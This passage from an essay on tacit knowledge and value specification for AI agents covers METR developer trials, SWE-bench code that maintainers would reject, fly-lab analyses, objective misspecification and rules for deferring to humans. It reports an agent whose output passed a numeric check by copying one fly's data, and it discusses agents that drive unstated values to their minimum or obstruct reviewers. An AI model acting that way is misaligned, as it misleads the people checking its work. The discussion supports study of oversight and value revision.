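Relational knowledge is the easiest for an agent to obtain, because people can state it once they see the need. But if an agent takes "misc" for junk, neither the agent nor the manager has a reason to bring it up. In most office work, somatic knowledge matters only where it involves perception, and examples convey that better than explanations do. Collective knowledge is difficult because the relevant custom may be local or newer than the agent's training data.

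Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, base an argument about delegation on this last kind. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An organisation delegates parts of its goals to its members but never specifies those parts completely. The members fill the gap with context, common sense and norms such as not embarrassing the company, which they pick up in daily contact with one another. Datasets for training AI systems often omit this context, so a system may pursue its assigned task and miss the wider situation. Chin and colleagues therefore advise organisations not to delegate such tasks fully.

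They illustrate the danger with a Starbucks promotion in South Korea. On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" with the slogan "Thwack it on the table". Many people took this as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost the job. According to the company's internal investigation, somebody had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan.

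This example supports the argument only weakly. The date of the massacre is in any encyclopedia, so a large language model has almost certainly encountered it. If nobody told the tool when the promotion would run, it lacked a fact that anyone could have typed in. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, none of them raised the history, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Most of these people presumably knew what 18 May means in South Korea, but they did not apply that knowledge to the promotion.

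### Two errors in a fly laboratory

Passi and Singh describe clearer examples from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents perform routine analyses.

In one test, researchers had filmed a group of fruit flies while an LED turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speeds with the light on and off. The researchers expected it to calculate each fly's average speed in both conditions and then average the results across the group.

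The agent returned a tidy file that passed the test because its numbers fell within the tolerance. The team had to review the agent's steps to find that it had in effect duplicated the data from one fly, which had an unusually large number of labels, to represent all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

An invented example shows why the check failed. Suppose three flies speed up by 1, 5 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 5. An agent that looks only at the middle fly also reports 5, but it would have reported 1 or 9 if it had looked at one of the others. A single fly also gives no measure of how much flies differ, which a biologist needs to tell whether the light has a dependable effect.

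The unwritten norm was "compute per fly, then average", because each fly is one piece of evidence about how flies respond, even if it was recorded for thousands of frames.

The other case concerns how flies walk. The agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. Software recorded the position of each leg tip in every frame. The agent had to turn position into velocity, smooth the jagged result, and label values below 20 as stance and values above 20 as swing. The labels make sense only while a fly is walking, so the agent also had to use a separate file that recorded whether the fly was walking in each frame.

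Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick test for such an analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if he plotted the two leg tips, one line should rise as the other fell. If the lines didn't do this, an earlier step had gone wrong.

But he also described an error that this test would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame, even though the code runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot. The unwritten norm is to confirm that frame numbers in different files refer to the same instant before combining the files.

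Both norms are relational in Collins's sense. Each can be stated in one sentence that Ryo's colleagues would have understood immediately, but it is hard to foresee that an agent needs to be told. A researcher who hands data to a new colleague does not usually say, "Please don't copy one fly's measurements to stand for the rest." Nobody can list every such warning in advance, although each is easy to write once an agent has made the mistake.

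### What software projects reveal

Software offers larger samples, because developers keep detailed records and every project has customs that its members have not written down.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports on two trials with experienced open-source developers. In both, developers listed tasks on their own projects in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the original trial, which ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

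METR's paper on that trial suggested that AI tools may have slowed developers partly because the tools lacked knowledge they could not get from the code. Other possible causes it suggested were that the tools were unreliable, that the projects were large and complex, and that the developers knew their code so well that there was little room for help. The trial varied only whether a developer could use AI, so it cannot separate these causes. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant finds the slowdown plausible but stresses that it applies to selected tasks and to the models of early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

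The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the figures probably miss the largest gains. Some developers had trouble recording their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much.

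The new group worked on a more varied set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If unwritten knowledge were the main obstacle, we might expect AI to help this group more, since young projects have had less time to accumulate customs. The estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that we can conclude almost nothing from the difference.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines unwritten standards more directly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, on which an automated grader runs tests to decide whether an agent's code works. METR asked four maintainers from three such projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written contributions and say whether they would accept them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

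Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the contributions that passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. The researchers mixed in human contributions already known to be good and used the maintainers' verdicts on those to correct for inconsistent judgements. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the grader's pass rate, according to daily.dev's summary of the study.

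A smaller METR comparison in August 2025 had a similar result. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but reviewers found that none of its passing work was ready to merge without changes.

Only part of this gap can come from tacit knowledge. Poor code quality was one reason for rejection in the larger study, and quality often depends on a project's customs. But maintainers also rejected contributions for breaking other code or failing to do their main job, ordinary mistakes that the tests had missed. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments, so METR does not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do.

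### Does writing the customs down help?

Many projects now keep an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents read at the start of a session. If agents fall short because they lack local knowledge, these files should improve their results.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents with and without such files on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and CTXBENCH. The agents generally followed the files, and so tested their code and explored the project more thoroughly, but their performance did not improve significantly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study in which agents with these files took less time and processed less text, but criticizes that study for not controlling for how the file's contents reached the agent.

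Local knowledge may still be important, because an experiment on instruction files cannot measure the value of what their writers left out. The SWE-bench tests also check whether the code works, whereas a project's customs mostly concern how people there want code to look and where they want it to go. An agent could therefore follow every custom in the file and score no higher on the tests. To find out whether the files help with customs, researchers could ask maintainers to judge contributions made with and without a file, without telling them which was which.

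### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies the people who direct the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale. It considered how precise the user's directions were, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The rating applied to the task rather than the person's job. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert if she told Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script had to enforce and noticed the case it got wrong at the end of the month.

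Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

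A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The comparisons by expertise adjust for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

A serious problem remains after these adjustments. The expertise rating and the measure of success both come from the same transcript, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work afterwards, and it was studying its own product.

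The report also measures expertise only where it shows in a transcript. The accountant's knowledge is explicit when she lists the reconciliation rules, but closer to tacit when she recognises a wrong result that she might not have thought to mention beforehand. The data do not separate these two kinds of knowledge, but they do show that most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working grasp of the subject helped more than deep mastery.

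### When intuition deserves trust

If people contribute something they cannot fully explain, others need a way to tell when to rely on it. Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters and nurses, examined this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that an intuition is likely to be skilled only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person has had long practice with good feedback to learn those cues.

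A fire commander's work meets both conditions reasonably well, because fires in buildings follow patterns and the effects of a bad decision soon become visible. Stock picking does not, because share prices already reflect most of the available cues. Fire commanders and stock pickers may feel equally confident, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Ryo has good grounds for trusting his judgment of a plot, because walking flies move their legs in a regular pattern and he can check the plot against the video. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They had good grounds for judging their own code, but not for judging how much AI helped them, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken with AI if they had worked without it, or without AI if they had used it.

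The office manager's intuitions are also uneven. She probably knows which files her colleagues use, because they complain the same day if one goes missing. She may be bad at judging which old documents are safe to delete, since a missing lease might not matter for years. An agent should ask her who uses a file, but for rare and delayed losses, a fixed rule such as archiving files instead of deleting them is safer than her hunch.

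Experts also need practice to keep their skills. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a study of experienced doctors who examine the colon for growths. After a few months of routine AI assistance, they found fewer growths in examinations without it than they had before. If routine use of agents has a similar effect in other work, an organisation cannot assume that its experts will keep the tacit knowledge it relies on them for.

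### What models learn from examples

Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge, recognising a face, now counts against the view that only people have such knowledge. Engineers have trained systems to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone having to explain how recognition works.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* turns this into a general argument. For decades, engineers built "expert systems" by trying to write specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The paper argues that such rules could never capture expert judgement, because it depends on many factors that vary continuously and affect one another. A trained model can represent these relationships without rules. On this view, the model's most valuable abilities are those that nobody can write out.

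The paper says that the obstacle is the structure of rules, and that no number of them would be enough. That seems too strong, since a computer runs every trained model by a fixed procedure. However, nobody could write that procedure out as instructions for an agent.

The argument is still a strong reply to the claim that agents lack tacit knowledge altogether. It also weakens Chin and colleagues' argument, which relies partly on a 2015 paper about missing common sense, written before large language models existed. A model trained on so much human writing has learned many customs that no one set out to teach it.

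Training mainly teaches an agent patterns that occur in many examples, so it cannot supply facts about one office that appear nowhere in the data. The agent can learn these facts on the job from access logs, past reviews or corrections, if somebody gives it access and it keeps what it learns.

An agent may also fail to use what its model has learned. Statisticians have long warned against treating repeated measurements of one animal as if they came from many animals, and a current model would very likely explain the mistake if asked. The agent in the fly laboratory still made it. Ryle's distinction between being able to state a rule and acting on it at the right moment applies here.

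Even if models acquire all the relevant skill, the people responsible for the models' work still need some of it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* describes researchers who publish AI-produced results and then cannot answer questions about them, and it calls such results explicit knowledge without a root. The results may be correct, but nobody involved is well placed to notice if they aren't.

### What instructions can and cannot contain

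The biologists in Passi and Singh's study argued about how much of their method to write into an agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would give away the solution, leaving the agent only to assemble parts that scientists had already designed. Other scientists also could not be expected to write that much.

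Ryo ran a small comparison of a minimal and a maximal prompt. He expected the minimal prompt to make the agent explore more and produce more text, but the maximal prompt used more text and so cost more to run. The agent also did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. One informal experiment cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that detailed instructions can improve the work while making it more expensive.

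Much relational knowledge belongs in the instructions once somebody has noticed it:

- Facts about the setting, such as where the good copy of the budget is or which files count frames from one.
- Procedures, such as computing a result for each fly before averaging.
- Checks, such as plotting both legs and confirming that they alternate.
- Limits, such as never deleting a file permanently.
- Examples of acceptable and unacceptable work, which can convey a standard that nobody has managed to define.

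Other things are hard to write down. The manager cannot include a fact she doesn't know she will need, or say how much each consideration should count in a case she has not imagined. She may also be unclear about her own aims. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes human goals as partly hidden and changing, and recommends that people keep refining any written version of them. She will form some of her criteria only when she sees what the agent has done.

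The instructions also cannot make the agent recognise "scan_0047" as a lease. The manager can add "Ask before deleting anything you can't identify", which covers many files she has not thought of, but the agent must then detect when it has failed to identify a file.

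## How an agent's values are set, and why people revise them

Even with good instructions, the agent in the shared folder has to make trade-offs, and how it makes them depends on its value structure. Somebody has to supply that structure, and people often change their minds about it once they see the results.

### Four forms of value structure

The simplest way to set an agent's values is with a weighted score. The manager, or a developer acting for her, lists the features that matter, decides how to measure each one and gives each a weight. Suppose a deletion earns one point per megabyte freed and loses 50 points for every colleague who opened the file in the past year. The agent then deletes a 120-megabyte video that two colleagues opened, because the score is 20, but keeps it if three did, because the score is −30. The arithmetic is explicit, but the choice of 50 points is an unexplained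 judgement. So is the assumption that people open the files they need, which means that no points are deducted for deleting the lease if nobody has opened it in the past year.

The manager can rank rules instead of setting exchange rates. A lower rule then counts only when the higher ones leave a choice open. If "never delete a contract" ranks above "free as much space as possible", no amount of space can justify deleting the lease. But it is hard to find an order that works in every case. A top rule that protects any file opened this year would also protect a ten-gigabyte duplicate opened by accident. The agent also has to use judgement to decide whether a file is a contract.

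Developers can also have the agent learn a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, from people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe the usual procedure. People choose between pairs of results, developers train a neural network to predict those choices, and they derive the reward from its predictions. A common formula for the prediction is

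P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Nobody has to state a standard, so this method suits tacit knowledge. But the reward depends on who chose, what they noticed and which pairs they saw. If no pair included a lease, the reward for deleting one is an extrapolation.

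The last form is a set of written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. People supply the principles, and preferably the reasons for them, and the model interprets them in each case. For example, a model told to "respect your colleagues' work" has to use its own judgement about whether it may move a colleague's file to an archive.

Developers can combine these forms. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent whose reward could include the number of tests its code passes, a score learned from human ratings, and a constitution. Each form still leaves something out, and how much that matters depends partly on how hard the agent pursues what it includes.

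### What happens to a value the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, a person cares about a number of attributes of the world but can name only some of them in the agent's objective. They assume that:

- More of any attribute is better for the person, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.
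- The objective rises with every attribute it names and ignores the others.
- The agent keeps going until its objective is as high as it can be, or rises without limit.

They prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could raise its score by reducing that attribute to increase a named one, so it would not have settled.

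As a simplified example, suppose the agent spends 12 hours a week on the shared folder, divided between removing duplicates, renaming files and checking which documents people still need. The value of each job is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour on a job adds less than the one before. The total value is highest at four hours each, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.0.

If the manager's objective covers only duplicates and names, an hour of checking adds nothing to the agent's score, so the agent uses that hour for the other jobs.

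| Hours on duplicates, names, checking | Agent's score | True value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score rises at every step while the true value falls. Most of the loss comes at the end, when giving up the last hour of checking accounts for 0.79 of the total 1.10. A manager who looked in early would see a rising score and very little harm. If she reviews the work at the end and adds checking to the objective, the agent goes back to four hours each and the weekly value returns to 6.0, but this does not restore anything the agent deleted in the meantime.

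The loss in this example is limited because the agent cannot spend less than zero hours on checking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can grow without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world a long way in any direction is either impossible or worse for the person. In their example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their objective includes only revenue and engagement. The true value rises for a while and then falls, as it does with every other pair of the four attributes.

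### Why repeated updating can help

If there are only three goods, the manager can add the missing one to the agent's objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person can never list everything she cares about, so at each review she either changes which attributes the objective includes or switches the agent off.

Reviews alone do not guarantee a good outcome, because a destructive agent could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before the person had time to react. The only safe choice would be to switch such an agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to increase the named ones. The person should then name the attributes that currently give her the most value for the resources they use. As long as the agent makes only small changes, every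 increase in its score is a real improvement, so she has to choose again before the changes become too large.

The guarantee that the process reaches the best outcome also requires the agent to leave unnamed attributes unchanged. Suppose the manager can name only two jobs at a time, and the hours start at 6 for duplicates, 6 for renaming and 0 for checking. She names renaming and checking, and the agent divides their six hours equally, which gives 6, 3 and 3 and a value of 5.91. Next she names duplicates and checking, which gives 4.5, 3 and 4.5 and a value of 5.97. Further reviews bring the value as close to 6.0 as she likes, even though she never names all three jobs at once.

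This is a good argument for updating an agent's values while it works, but it assumes that the reviewer knows which attribute matters most at each review. A manager who has forgotten the lease doesn't know that it is at risk. The argument also assumes that the agent works slowly enough for the reviewer to keep up and doesn't obstruct her. On the other hand, an agent that does one job and stops may never push its objective far enough to cause serious harm.

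Marklund and colleagues examine very capable agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. They give conditions under which almost any such objective leads to catastrophe, because making it safe would take an impractical amount of information from the designer, whether she writes the objective by hand, learns it from choices or derives it from a constitution. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their agent knows its environment and always finds the best plan for its objective. An office assistant is far less capable, so the result is more relevant to future systems than to the shared folder example.

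### Treating an objective as evidence

An agent could also take its objective less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent treat its stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer chose that objective with particular situations in mind, so the agent infers what the true objective might be. The main assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, is that designers tend to choose objectives that give good results in the setting they designed them for.

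The inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective) × P(true objective).

Suppose the manager writes "delete anything unedited for a year" after looking through a subfolder of old party photos. She may want all old files gone, or only old files with no legal importance. Both wishes lead to the same deletions in the photo folder, so she would have been equally likely to write the instruction either way. The instruction therefore gives the agent no reason to favour either reading.

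The difference matters when the agent reaches the lease. Suppose deleting it is worth 1 if she wants all old files gone and −100 if she cares about legal importance. Even if the agent gives the second reading only a 2% probability, the expected value of deletion is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so it should keep the lease. Her instruction would have been much better evidence that she wanted leases deleted if she had written it while looking at a folder full of expired ones.

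*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer considered only clear weather. It recommends that designers write a separate objective for each environment, then combines these objectives as evidence about what the designers want. The manager could write one instruction for the photos in the folder and another for the correspondence.

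Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach can reduce harmful side effects in new settings. The agent still needs a set of candidates for the true objective, with a prior probability for each. If none of the candidates includes legal importance, the agent will delete the lease without registering any uncertainty. With this method, an agent can detect its own uncertainty, but deciding whether to act or ask is a separate problem.

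### Standards that form during judging

Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer already knows, at least implicitly, what she wants. But in *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people work out part of what they want while they judge results.

In one study, nine professionals who build software with language models had to create automatic checks for a model's answers. The model had extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, had the participants grade some answers as good or bad, and selected the checks that best matched their grades.

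The participants needed criteria to grade answers, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new type of bad answer, while others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two participants at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

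Hashtags caused a similar problem. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but one participant meant that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked only for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. A participant who had started to reconsider the hashtag rule said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

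Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people who spent up to 40 minutes on one kind of task. The study does show how easily even experienced people with a simple task can fail to determine their criteria in advance, but not that their later criteria were better.

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, observed something similar in 12 practitioners who used a language model to score essays, products, CVs or patients for triage. Most discovered criteria gradually as they looked at the scores, partly because they could not take in the full range of cases beforehand. One asked whether the criteria would ever be exhaustive. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent, but the later one extends the finding to more varied tasks.

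### Preferences constructed during elicitation

Psychologists have found that the way researchers ask about a preference can affect the answer. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the gamble with the likelier prize but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. If they were reporting a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing should have produced the same order. Slovic later argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking influences the preference they construct.

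A manager who rates files by importance may rank them differently than she would by choosing between pairs. Two forms of value structure, a weighted score based on her ratings and a reward learned from her choices, could therefore disagree even if both recorded her answers perfectly.

Another study, by Christopher Hsee (1996), suggests why seeing more cases can improve a judgement. He asked people to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the undamaged one offered more, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anybody can see that a cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with. Similarly, the manager may judge a file by its untidy name until she sees it next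 to others and notices that it is the only signed copy.

Preferences that people construct in the course of being asked are still preferences. But their answers can depend on how they are asked, so a designer who wants to record what people value has to decide which way of asking gives the answer those people would stand by.

### Better judgement or inconsistency?

When the manager changes her mind about a file, she may have noticed something new, or she may be tired. She may also be reacting to a change in wording, or her answers may simply vary from day to day.

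In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, to measure how much their judgements vary. Each round included six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea that appeared both times. The researchers were not told beforehand that an idea would be repeated. The agreement between the two overall ratings of that idea was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than measurement noise.

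The researchers' priorities were steadier. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much weight the researchers gave to eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change between the rounds. This result is compatible with criteria drift, because the study supplied the eight qualities and the researchers could not add others.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher. But their average rating of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points, and the improvement disappeared after correction for each person's shift. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as drift in human standards, but the rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant, so the data could also reflect ordinary inconsistency. Either way, an agent tuned to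 one round of answers will learn some noise along with the person's values.

Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), offers a way to separate the two. A person starts with her moral judgements, leaving out those she made when upset, unsure or likely to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that explain the remaining judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they fit together. In the wider version, she also considers rival principles and relevant facts.

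Suppose the manager keeps one supplier's old quotation and, 150 files later, tells the agent to delete another. She can test the change with a few questions:

- Was she rested and paying attention both times?
- Can she give a reason, such as that the second supplier has gone out of business?
- Does she accept what that reason implies for the files she has already judged?
- Does she give the same answer tomorrow, with the files in a different order and the question in different words?

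If her reason is sound, she has learned something, and the agent should apply it to other files. If she has no reason and her answer changes again later that day, the agent should not treat the change as a new value. Developers can include part of this test by repeating some earlier cases, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

The participants in Shankar's study show why consistency alone is not enough. One twice gave a bad grade to match earlier grades, even though the answer didn't seem bad. That made the grades more consistent but less accurate as a record of what the participant thought. In reflective equilibrium, the participant could have revised the earlier grades instead. The participants who changed their rule from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have realised that the first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model produced. They could test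 this by asking whether they would still accept "most" from a model that could manage "all".

One limit of reflective equilibrium is that judgements can fit together and still rest on an arbitrary starting point. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last digits of their social security number, and then asked for the highest price they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more, yet they ranked similar goods in a sensible order. Later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind found weaker ones, but the example still shows that this can happen. Reflective equilibrium also takes time, so the manager can use it to settle a policy on old quotations, but not for every file.

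### Getting a revision to take effect

A better judgement about an agent's values is useful only if the agent's behaviour changes with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the meaning of the written criterion for each answer, while leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand. Some errors may remain, but they are unlikely to explain such low figures. Stronger models may do better, but a manager who rewrites a principle should still check how the agent now handles some old cases.

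Revisions can also have unintended effects. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, one participant wanted to correct a few scores and found that the model had rescored everything, while another expected a broad change but affected very few candidates. Their system, Attune, compares records in pairs and derives criteria and rules from the comparisons. Users can edit these, and each edit constrains the next round of scoring. Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law tested the system and quickly came to trust its criteria. That trust makes the system easier to use, but if people form preferences while answering, a suggested criterion may influence the standard they end up with.

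In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) want to make goals explicit in the agent's design. They point to an older type of agent that keeps separate records of what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. These records give people a place to inspect and change its goals. Agents built on language models usually lack them. Dignum and Dignum describe one that books sensible flights to a conference, but next time books the return for the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using language models for particular parts, such as the practical details of an action. The traditional part can then check the result. This design makes revisions more reliable, but somebody still has to think of the goal "stay until the last session" before the agent can record it.

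### Whose values count

So far the manager has been revising her own values, but the folder also contains other people's files. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process, which includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. The review shows how researchers understand the problem, but not whether any particular process works.

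Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard" and "soft" ethics to self-adaptive systems, which monitor their surroundings and change their own behaviour as they run. Hard ethics consists of legal and safety requirements, and soft ethics covers the choices that remain within those limits. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but people can reasonably disagree about how far it should disturb wildlife or intrude on residents' privacy to get better data. The right balance may also change with the season and the place.

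Autili and colleagues want designers to specify how the system will collect, represent and update such preferences, rather than set the preferences in advance. The system would negotiate between the people affected, stay within the hard limits and record the reasons for each trade-off. They present this as a research agenda and have not built the system. Their open questions include how to update values from feedback without letting people manipulate the system, and how to include people who are affected but cannot take part.

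In *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024) had already sketched a possible design in which each person has a Connector, software they control that represents their values. A Mediator enforces the law and negotiates trade-offs between the Connectors and the system, and an independent auditor checks the arrangement. In a hospital emergency department, a patient could use a Connector to give up priority to an elderly patient, while a clinician could set preferences about overtime.

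This gives more people a say, but somebody still has to decide how the Mediator weighs a patient's privacy against a clinician's overtime. That decision is a value structure too, with the same gaps as any other. A frightened patient in pain is also poorly placed to make a considered judgement, so the system should be cautious about treating an offer to wait longer as a settled preference.

The office manager faces a smaller version of this problem. She can change what "old" means for her own drafts as often as she likes. For the other team's files, her judgement is only one of several, however careful it is. If a former employee has a legal right to have a personnel file deleted, neither team's preferences should decide whether the agent keeps it.

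## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

An agent that is unsure about a file can delete it, leave it alone or ask the manager. Asking about every file would save her little or no work, but an agent that never asks may delete the lease. The agent therefore needs a rule for deferral, which means handing a decision to a person instead of acting. The rule should compare what her judgement adds with the time and effort needed to get it.

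### The basic rule

According to *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel suggested in 1999 that an agent should hand over a decision if doing so has a higher expected utility than deciding alone. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

An agent working alone acts if the expected value of acting is above zero. Otherwise it does nothing, which counts as zero. If it asks, it gets the expected value of whatever the person decides, minus the cost of her time and of the delay. It should therefore defer when

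expected value with her decision − the larger of (expected value of acting, 0) > cost of asking and waiting.

The left-hand side is what her judgement adds. It is zero if her answer never changes what the agent would have done anyway.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, so an agent on its own should do nothing. If it asks, the person approves a good action with probability g and a bad one with probability b, and asking costs c. Deferring is then worth

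6g − 8b − c.

| Reviewer | g | b | Value of deferring if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Careless | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Approves everything | 1 | 1 | −3.0 |

With a perfect reviewer, deferring is worth 6 − c, where c is the value lost by asking, so the agent should ask if c is less than 6. Deferring becomes worse than doing nothing when 8b + c is greater than 6g, where g and b are the reviewer's chances of approving a good action and a bad one. If c is 1 and she approves 90% of good actions, deferring is worse than doing nothing once she approves more than 55% of bad ones. Even if c is 0, she has to be at least a third more likely to approve a good action than a bad one for deferring to be no worse than doing nothing. If she approves everything, the agent gets the result of acting alone, minus c. Reviewers' error rates have to be measured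 to know which of these cases describes them.

Under the rule, an agent should also sometimes act without consulting a good judge. If the action has a 90% chance of being good, acting alone is worth 9 − 2 = 7. The careful reviewer would stop most of the bad actions, but she would also reject a tenth of the good ones. Deferring to her is therefore worth 8.1 − 0.4 − 1 = 6.7.

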